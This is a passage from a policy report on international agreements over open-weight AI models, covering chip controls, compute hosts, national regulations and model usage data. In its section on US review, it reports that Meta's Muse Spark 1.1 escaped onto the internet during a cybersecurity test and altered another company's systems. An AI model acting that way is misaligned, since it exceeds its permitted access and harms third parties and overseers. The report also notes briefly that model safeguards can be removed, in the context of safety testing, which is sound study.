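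If a shortage of chips does encourage release, the aims of an agreement can conflict. Tighter limits on chips would make China's next models somewhat weaker but give their developers more reason to publish them. Looser limits might lead Moonshot or Z.ai to sell access to its best models instead. No one has measured how strong this effect is, and a negotiator should not count on it. But the possibility is a reason to discuss chips and releases in the same talks.

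### Whether chip controls slow open-weight developers

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware will largely fail to slow China. Smuggling is widespread and profitable, and developers can compensate for weak hardware with better algorithms, as DeepSeek did by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Countries also compete over how widely they use AI as well as over who has the best model, and small models are often enough for widespread use. Gomes cites DeepSeek-R1 as proof that controls can't prevent highly capable models from emerging.

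These arguments show that controls don't stop Chinese developers, but controls could still slow them. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Without the controls, Chinese developers would have had both their efficient methods and more chips. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so better-equipped American laboratories could use them too.

The people with the most direct knowledge tend to describe the shortage as a real handicap. Besides Liang Wenfeng, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has suggested that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed. Both have an interest in asking for more support, but admitting weakness is also awkward for companies trying to win customers.

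Beijing also restricts chips, which makes the matter harder to judge. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this stockpile has nearly as much computing power as the middle estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, enough to repeat the Kimi K2.5 training run in about 17 days.

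Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese open-weight developers by months rather than years. They seem to have affected how many people those developers can serve more than whether they can release a good model. Part of the chip shortage is now Beijing's own choice, so an American offer to relax controls would be worth less in negotiations than it would have been in 2023.

### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

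The United States once tried to sort the whole world by access to compute. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, put countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
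- Most other countries could each import about 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027. Small orders did not count, and a government could double its allowance by agreeing to American security standards.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau, remained largely cut off.

To be in the first group, a country mainly needed government safeguards against the diversion of chips to unauthorised users and an AI industry likely to serve American and allied security. The rule also barred an American cloud company with general approval to build abroad from putting more than 7% of its AI compute in any one country of the middle group.

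These are reasons to trust a country, but they don't show how much an agreement needs it. New Zealand was in the first group, although its participation would change little. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle group because chips might leak from them, and that risk is why their cooperation would be valuable. The ordering suits a coalition that wants to outpace China, such as the coalition of democracies that *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes. It would be a poor guide to which countries to approach about open-weight releases, since it put China last. The rule also divided the European Union, with ten members in the first group and 17 in the second, despite their single market.

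In any case, the limits were too high to prevent the training of capable open models. Running at the same 40% of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s could repeat the Kimi K2.5 training run in under four days. The limits were meant to keep the largest clusters in trusted countries.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted every published model, on the ground that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. Although the rule ranked countries by AI risk, it affected who could build open-weight models only indirectly, through its controls on chips.

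Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. It later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including the H200, and put a 25% tariff on them.

### What replaced it

A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and extends licensing from the shipment of chips to their rental. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. Services that recommend products or posts are exempt.

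Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Repeating the Kimi K2.5 training run on that many chips would take about seven months. A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting the job between networked sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Running a few copies of K3 takes far fewer chips, so the rule affects training and large-scale services but not small users.

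The same rule introduced the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Thailand and four other countries, which it classifies as having a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also removes the control on closed weights, according to the law firm. Washington now names a few countries instead of classifying nearly all of them, and relies more on where the customer has its headquarters.

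### Thailand, Malaysia and the Gulf

Countries that host computing power can add to an agreement to restrict access to it. Suppose a developer must rent chips abroad and any one of three host countries could provide enough. The chip supplier can block the rental alone by refusing to sell to any of the hosts. If the supplier doesn't take part, all three hosts must refuse to rent to the developer. Averaged over every order in which the four could join the agreement, the supplier accounts for three-quarters of its value and each host for one-twelfth.

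The result is reversed if the hosts already have the chips, because the supplier can't take them back. The supplier then accounts for nothing and each host for a third. In practice, the supplier can still threaten to withhold the next shipment. The November rule, for instance, gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

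Thailand fits the example closely. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies use data centres in Thailand and Malaysia to train models, and American officials have accused Moonshot of using Thai chips for K3. Yet Thailand's own contribution is small as long as other countries have chips to rent. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) also warns that the rule could raise the costs of Thai data centres and favour American cloud companies, which can qualify for exemptions. A government that bears those costs without having helped to write the rule has little reason to enforce it with enthusiasm. Negotiators should approach Thailand together with its neighbours, because a promise from one country would mainly shift the business to another.

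Malaysia has shown more willingness than ability to enforce controls on AI chips. It began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a seizure of servers declared as electrical components. Trade records suggest that much more gets through. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

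One reason for the difficulty, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament, is that Malaysia lacks proper records of who imports the chips. It has asked the United States for the companies' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). American exporters know who bought the chips, and Malaysian inspectors can check whether the chips are still in the building, so each government contributes much more when the other takes part. Malaysia should therefore rank above Thailand for joint management of compute, at least if Washington is willing to share its records.

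The Gulf states are a different kind of host because they have the money to build much larger data centres, and the Emirates also has its own developers. They still depend on American chips. The November rule restored licensing for several groups of countries that worry Washington, including one with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. While they depend on these chips, the United States can set conditions on new clusters without a wider agreement. The Gulf governments could contribute by checking who uses the chips after delivery and turning away developers that had left an agreement elsewhere.

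That could quickly become important if a Gulf state filled a large data centre and then fell out with Washington, so it would be best to agree on terms before the chips arrive. War is another uncertainty. Epoch judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, during the war in Iran, could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The Gulf states are among the more attractive partners for a jointly built public model because they could contribute both money and chips, but the other partners would want a second site outside the region.

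## Regulatory positions

A country's regulatory position is what its government wants to happen to open-weight models and what its laws let it do about them. A country can have leading developers, a large model hub or thousands of rented chips and still lack the legal power, or the wish, to do anything about a release. A single label such as "pro-open" or "restrictive" leaves out most of what a negotiator needs to know. In October 2026, for example, China proposed export controls on its largest AI models and, in the same document, almost automatic permission to publish them.

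### Five parts of a position

It helps to look at five parts separately, because each can raise or lower a country's priority:

- Declared policy is what leaders and ministries say they want. It shows which proposals a government would reject at once, but it is weak evidence of what the government will do. A government that praises openness is a poor prospect for a general limit on releases and a good one for a jointly built public model.
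- Law in force matters in two opposite ways. A government that already has a suitable law can carry out an agreement without waiting for its parliament. But if the law already requires what the agreement would ask for, the country's signature adds little.
- Reach beyond the border is the power to bind foreign companies. Australia, which has no leading developer, got Hugging Face to change its terms for users everywhere. Long reach makes a country more useful, unless it can already achieve the same result alone.
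- Capacity to enforce includes skilled testers, access to information and penalties large enough to matter. A strict law without these is worth little, and good testers can be worth a lot without any law.
- Direction of change affects the timing of an approach more than its importance. A clause is much easier to add to a draft than to a finished law, so a country that is writing its rules may deserve a call before a more important country whose rules are settled.

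### The American review and its missing models

Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) provides for voluntary government access to AI models before release. Little about the review programme is public, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed some officials' proposals for export controls on Chinese open models, and also won an exemption from safety review.

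For closed models, the programme may be voluntary in name only. MacCarthy points out that a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. The threat is credible because Washington has used such a power on Anthropic, a leading US developer. A Shenzhen trade bulletin of 6 July 2026 reports that the Commerce Department withdrew an export-control order on the company's core AI models.

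The exemption has an odd result in the case of Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a mistake by the testing company, Irregular, and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, when it was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the programme as MacCarthy describes it, the government could examine version 1.1, which Meta can still switch off, but not version 1.2, which Meta could not switch off once the weights were published.

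A common defence of the exemption is that reviewing open models is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. That is true but not very convincing, since the provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. A better answer is that the ease of removing safeguards is a reason to review open models, because the review should inform the decision whether to publish a model at all. Testers can remove the refusals themselves, see what the model can do, and advise on that decision.

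The blacklist and sanctions that Washington threatened in July would have punished Moonshot for how it allegedly made K3, regardless of the model's capabilities. Two days after those threats, more than 200 companies and organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open weights spread AI through the economy, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one provider. Anthropic did not sign it, but Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face did, as did OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed.

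The letter concedes that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company can. The argument about outside researchers is sound for flaws that someone can still fix, though a fix reaches only the users who install it. The argument about defenders supports giving them early access at least as well as it supports publication, and Commey's model suggests that early access followed by release can be the better policy.

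The signatories also defend ordinary distillation but want narrow legal remedies for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They favour rigorous evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. An American negotiator could therefore probably win much of the industry's support for common tests, but would face strong opposition to any rule that restricted models over suspected harms.

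Since July, Washington has acted mainly on chips. Cheung and Wang observed in August that the United States had no legal tool for controlling published weights, and the November rule on remote access to chips does not provide one. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei had written in June that Chinese open models could spread worldwide in a way that American regulation "finds hard to block".

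American policy also reverses often. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 set safety standards and reporting duties for advanced developers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that only voluntary guidelines remained. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months. Executive Order 14409 rests on the same kind of authority as the 2023 order, so a later president could withdraw it just as quickly. Other governments should want an American commitment written into a statute, or at least into contracts with the developers.

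None of this lowers the United States' priority by much, because it has the leading closed models, the largest hub and the chips. Its regulatory position mostly affects what to ask for, and the obvious request is to extend the existing review to open models. MacCarthy adds the tactical argument that Chinese developers would have something to gain from a common standard if the United States required any model sold in its market, open or closed, to pass a safety review. By exempting open models, the United States gives up that leverage before talks begin.

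### Openness and control in Beijing

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government insists on both AI development and security, knows the two can conflict and has not yet decided how to have both. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some listeners took to mean that China had settled its position. But the second of the four views Xi offered on AI development called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise give development and security equal emphasis.

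There is also a security argument for open weights in China. Cheung and Wang explain that an agency that holds a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign company can cut off its access. This is a good reason for the state to want the weights of Chinese models, but a weaker reason to let foreigners have them, because a ministry could get a copy privately from the developer. It is probably safer to expect Beijing to keep supporting open weights at home than to expect it to tolerate every release abroad.

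Zhang Huibin gives one reason for exporting Chinese open models: countries that adopt them will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. Zhang calls this using technology to carry rules. It would give China some influence abroad without legal authority over foreigners. The extent of that influence is doubtful, because a developer in Nairobi who downloads Qwen takes on its file formats and perhaps some of its trained reluctance to discuss Chinese politics, but can retrain the model and has no obligation to Beijing.

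Chinese scholars have meanwhile been working out where to draw a line. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

1. Developers would register basic and general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under real export controls.
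3. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within a tightly controlled circle.

Huang Li goes further and proposes a negative list, which would bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. Read literally, few of the leading Chinese open models would pass the vulnerability test, because any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities.

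Officials were considering measures similar to these academic proposals. By early July the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to Cheung and Wang, officials there also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks covered restricting overseas access to the best models, including unreleased ones.

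### The draft export catalogue of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership or license use abroad, or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the destination, the use and the expected price.

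Rong Zhihui (2026) describes China's draft export rules for AI in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. A model's core technology is restricted if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Training on what Chinese law calls "important data" also makes a model restricted, whatever its size. The draft prohibits exports of models trained on the more sensitive "core data", and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

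The criteria cover different models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit but probably well under the limit on operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Apertus used, to reach 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and qualifies only through its ranking. A top-ten rule never goes out of date, but it always covers ten models, however harmless or dangerous they are, and it depends on whose ranking the ministry uses.

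What the draft does with restricted models is much milder than the list suggests. The commerce ministry's answers to reporters distinguish several routes by which a model can reach foreigners:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishing the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence, issued more or less on filing |
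| Running a restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Other overseas deployment of a restricted model | Needs an export licence |
| Access through a paid interface, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight versions on users' own devices | Outside the controls |

*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 财新网, also highlights that past open-model releases are exempt and future ones can get automatic licences. Practice so far is consistent with this. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then released models openly. On 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of a model over the size limit. Yuyuan Tantian has an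 interest in reassuring foreign customers, but anyone can check that the weights are available.

The draft's tiers resemble Chen's but lack their most important feature, a security assessment before developers can publish frontier models. The draft only requires developers to file a form. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a researcher describes "core" models as prohibited and "important" ones as restricted. These categories mostly rank models by the sensitivity of their training data rather than by how dangerous they are. A model that is very good at helping with biological weapons could therefore be released under an automatic licence if its developer had used only ordinary data.

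Hacking may be an exception. The draft prohibits exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts exports of technology for using AI to find vulnerabilities. These entries seem to cover specialised tools, but K3.1 Pro matches a strong closed model on simulated network attacks, and a strict official could argue that a general model like this contains the prohibited technology. Moonshot's release suggests that nobody in the ministry takes this view yet.

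*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 opinion column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, but isn't doing so. That seems right, and this ability is the most useful thing about the draft for an agreement. Before October, a Chinese promise to hold back dangerous models would have needed a new law. With the catalogue in force, the ministry could keep that promise by withdrawing the automatic licence from models that fail a test.

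Beijing has also shown that it will enforce such rules beyond its borders. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks of the deal's announcement, the state planning agency banned the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus confirmed that it would not go ahead. Rong treats the case as a main cause of the new controls. Moving to Singapore would probably not free Moonshot from Chinese rules either.

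The draft could obstruct the first of the four aims, common testing before release. Testers need a model's weights to examine how it behaves with its refusals trained away. The ministry treats a transfer of restricted technology from inside China to outside as an export, so Moonshot would presumably need an ordinary licence to send an unreleased model to the British AI Security Institute. The ministry already plans automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, and the final text could easily avoid the problem by adding safety testing to that list. Otherwise foreign testers would have to work on the developer's own servers or accept the results of Chinese testers.

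The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Lawyers who took part in the earlier consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that several AI entries had changed since the first version, partly in response to companies' requests, and that companies now want clearer operating instructions. Other governments now have a good but brief opportunity to ask for the testing exemption.

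### What the European Union requires of open models

Among the major powers, only the EU has a law, the AI Act, that sets specific duties for open general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the documentation but not from the copyright policy or the summary. Foreign open-source developers also don't need a representative in the EU.

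For a model to qualify as open-source, its developer must publish the weights, information about the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that makes some users buy separate commercial terms doesn't count as open-source. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to K3, so K3 probably doesn't qualify, although anyone can download its weights.

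The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models, for instance because of their abilities or number of users. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though for an open-weight model protection against theft makes sense only until the weights are published.

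Moonshot almost certainly trained K3 on more than about 16 trillion tokens, enough to put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half that amount, yet it was among the best open models of early 2026. Developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. The Commission can designate such models individually, but this makes up for the gap only if its staff notice them in time.

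The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public hub counts as putting it on the market. A developer can try to stay out of the EU market, as Meta did with its Llama 4 licence, which withheld rights to the model from people and companies based in the EU. This protects Meta from some duties but does little to stop a criminal in Europe from getting the model.

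Developers whose models cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that they will. This could give the EU weeks or months of warning before a release. The Act doesn't require approval before release, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For an open-weight model, such an order would have little effect after release.

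Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how it will use this power. Collecting a fine from Moonshot would be hard if the company has no assets in Europe, though the Commission could create difficulties for European companies that host or resell K3. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral committed to it early. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

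The code's drafters acknowledged that nobody can effectively monitor an open model after its release, and they emphasized safeguards and documentation before release. This is close to what an agreement on testing would need. The EU therefore scores high on law and reach, but its capacity to enforce is unproven. Mistral already has to test its largest models, so a European promise that it will do so would add little to an agreement. A promise to accept American or Chinese test results in place of European ones would add more, because it would give foreign developers a reason to take part.

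### Counting the EU as one or as 27

Lists of priority countries often include both the EU and France, which counts some of the same power twice. A workable rule is to list a bloc as one unit when a single authority can bind all its members on the matter in question, and otherwise to list the particular member states that hold the power.

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so the EU counts as a single partner for common testing. It also does for most rules on model hubs and inference providers, because these affect the single market. For compute, however, the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, though within an EU framework, and each member state decides which data centres it permits. National security remains a national responsibility under the EU treaties, and the AI Act excludes military uses. The Netherlands therefore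 belongs on the list separately from the EU for joint management of compute. For a jointly built public model, the partner could be either the EU or individual member states, since the EU already shares the cost of supercomputers with its members.

France's position is harder to classify because the Commission can legally bind Mistral without France's consent, but France helps decide what the Commission may do. During the AI Act negotiations in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation of the models underlying AI products instead of binding rules, partly out of concern for their own start-ups. They didn't get all they wanted, but their opposition shows that a deal with Brussels that damaged Mistral would meet resistance.

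If an agreement needs Mistral's restraint and the Commission would act only with French support, neither the Commission nor France can secure that restraint alone. Each therefore gets half the credit for its value. If the Commission would act without French support, France gets no credit. The truth is probably in between, so it makes sense to negotiate with the Commission and talk to France early.

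Other regional groups cannot be treated as a single negotiating party. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for example, has only a voluntary guide to AI governance, and no common authority could stop a data centre in Malaysia from taking a customer that Thailand had turned away. Negotiators might invite its members together but would need each one to sign.

### Britain, South Korea, Japan and India

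Britain has little law on the subject but unusually good testers. Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025, but the government did not introduce one that year. The AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation for access before release. It needs nobody's permission to test a model once the weights are public, which is how it was able to test K3.1 Pro. Britain is one of the first countries to approach for writing common tests, but one of the last for enforcing them against a reluctant developer.

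South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It sets safety requirements for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, though no Korean open-weight model is known to come near that threshold. It also requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

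Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes research and use. It lets the government investigate serious problems and give companies guidance, but contains no penalties. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments. Both countries could join an agreement on testing without repealing anything, but neither has an existing power to stop a model's release.

| | Declared policy on open weights | Law on releases | Reach abroad | Capacity to enforce | Direction |
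|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Supportive | None for open models | Long, through chips, hubs and clouds | High | Unstable |
| China | Supportive, with control | Registration; automatic licences proposed | Long over its own companies | High | Towards licensing |
| European Union | Supportive, with duties | Testing above a risk threshold | Long on paper | Untried | Into enforcement |
| Britain | No settled line | None specific | Short | Excellent testers, few powers | Slow |
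| South Korea | Supportive | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | Moderate on paper | Small fines | Grace period |
| Japan | Supportive | No penalties | Short | Guidance only | Settled for now |
| India | Supportive | None specific | Short | Existing laws | Settled for now |

Yuyuan Tantian argues that governments with no frontier developer could judge risks for themselves, because testing a leading model takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train one, and open weights let outsiders do the testing. This would raise the value of countries in the lower half of the table. The argument is right about hardware, but skilled testers are scarcer than Yuyuan Tantian suggests, and Britain's institute is useful because it has spent years hiring them. The argument also applies best to models that are already public, when test results come too late to prevent a release.

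### Starting with agreement or with conflict

Negotiators might start with countries whose laws already agree. Talks would be quick, and a common rule among several governments could become the standard that others adopt. Negotiators might instead start with countries whose laws conflict, because that is where an agreement would change something.

Governments with the same compute threshold may have different policy aims. South Korea and China both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but crossing it brings safety duties in South Korea and an export licence requirement in China. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵, but it also brings safety duties, so the South Korean rule is closer in purpose to the EU's than to China's. Governments can also share an aim without having any law in common.

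The EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan could agree fairly quickly that no developer should publish a model that fails a common test, but this would delay almost nothing while Chinese and American developers went on publishing. Starting with countries that already agree is better suited to writing the test. These governments could write a good one, and the British institute has already worked with its American counterpart on K3.

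Choosing countries by where their regulations conflict works better for controlling model releases, since it leads to the United States and China. This is partly a coincidence, however. India's reliance on voluntary commitments also conflicts with the EU's binding duties, but resolving that conflict would not hold back any frontier models. A conflict of laws is worth negotiating over only when the country has models, hubs or chips that the agreement needs. It also suggests that agreement is less likely, since laws often conflict because governments want different things.

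Neither rule accounts for how much law a country would have to change. A powerful country that needs only a small change is a better place to start than one that needs a large one, however far apart their present positions are. By this standard, China and the United States look more promising than their quarrels suggest. China would have to make one licence that is now automatic depend on a test result. The United States would have to extend an existing review programme to open models and find some consequence for those that fail. Finding a consequence is the harder part. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, so they have somewhere to discuss these changes.

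The small legal change could still be a large political one. Beijing would be giving foreigners some say over what Chinese companies publish, and Washington would be opposing most of its own technology industry. Britain, the EU and a few others could reasonably draft the test while talks with China and the United States continue. They should not settle it without those two countries, because Beijing will find a finished Western standard easier to refuse.

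## Users, adapted models and exposure to harm

Few countries have a leading developer, a large hub or a stock of advanced chips, but nearly all have people who use open-weight models. Those who want user countries in the talks give two reasons, market power and exposure, and often merge them. A country has market power if its purchases, procurement rules or conditions of access can change what developers do. It is exposed if it bears the harm when someone misuses a model, or when a model its companies rely on turns out to be flawed or gets no successor. Market power can add to what an agreement achieves, but exposure alone gives a country a stake in the agreement without any means of influencing it.

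### Paying customers and free users

A country's market power over a developer depends on how much money the developer would lose there. People who download weights and run them on their own machines usually pay the developer nothing, so a country can have millions of users but very little market power.

Suppose that testing a model before release would cost its developer $25 million, mostly in sales lost to the delay. Country P spends $60 million a year on the developer's hosted service and can bar the service until the tests are done. Country Q has ten times as many users, but they run downloaded copies and spend only $1 million. Only P can get the model tested, because the developer would lose more from P's ban than from testing. Three small countries that spend $10 million each could also get it tested, but only if all three act together. Joint procurement therefore works only when the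 buyers' combined spending is large enough, and small buyers who would be powerless alone may be worth approaching as a group.

The threat must also be credible. If P's hospitals and banks couldn't manage without the service, the developer might reasonably expect P to give in, so exposure can reduce P's market power.

A country can be exposed to misuse even if it has no users. Country D in the earlier example, which has vulnerable hospitals and no developers, is exposed in this way but has no market power. China is nearly the opposite in terms of dependence. Its government controls access to a huge market, and its developers supply most of the open weights it needs, though criminals could still use those weights against Chinese targets.

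### Whose models people use

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Counts for old models were still too high because some software downloads them automatically. For example, the test routine of vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. They therefore based their country rankings only on models less than a year old when downloaded.

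Over the whole period, American models had 27.5% of these downloads and Chinese models 6.3%. Among models created in the last year of the study, China led the United States by 17.1% to 15.8%. Another 57.6% went to models from individuals and international online groups, which the study assigns to no country. Some of them mainly repackage companies' models. Without that 57.6%, the shares are about 40% for China and 37% for the United States.

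These are the developers' countries, not the users'. The study therefore shows that Chinese companies have gained influence, but it doesn't show which governments could threaten their business or which would suffer if those companies stopped publishing models.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) comes closer to locating the users. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one. In 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026.

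The choice depended heavily on where the authors worked. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of the 2026 papers with a Chinese institution used Chinese open weights, against 9.2% of those with no observed link to China. Papers in the second group used other open weights twice as often as Chinese ones, at 18.5%. Much of the Chinese models' lead in science therefore comes from scientists in China, whose choices don't make any other country dependent on those models. Scientists may not be typical users, though. China blocks Hugging Face, so most of the site's visitors are presumably elsewhere, and its figures suggest considerable use of Chinese models abroad.

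### Counting Qwen's derived models

More models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen than from any other model family, but estimates of how many differ by a factor of two. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August 2026, according to its report, as quoted by Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times the number derived from all of Meta's models. Alibaba told reporters there were more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes a similar gap in downloads, with Alibaba claiming 3 billion and Hugging Face counting 2.045 billion for the year so far. Alibaba's totals may include other sites, such as its own ModelScope.

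The count also depends on how a derived model is defined. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that in mid-2025 about 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, while more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. Even the narrower counts are inconsistent. Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or 38,000 to 45,000 in all. But the total number of models based on Qwen grew by only about 38,000 between mid-2025 and August 2026, which would leave almost no growth in the second half of 2025. Either the counting rules changed or many models disappeared.

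Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, define derived models more strictly. They count a model only if its uploader tagged the parent model and it has more than five downloads, and they exclude copies merely converted to run on a home computer. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Which models to count depends on the purpose of the count. If testers found a serious flaw in Qwen, a hub would need to find every descendant, including converted copies. A government worried about dependence would want to know how many are in use, which is probably a much smaller number. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads. The count also leaves out derived models that companies never upload.

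### What download counts miss

Automated downloads make a model look more popular than it is, while private copies make it look less popular. A company can download a model once, copy it to hundreds of servers and serve millions of customers. Inference providers do the same on behalf of many companies.

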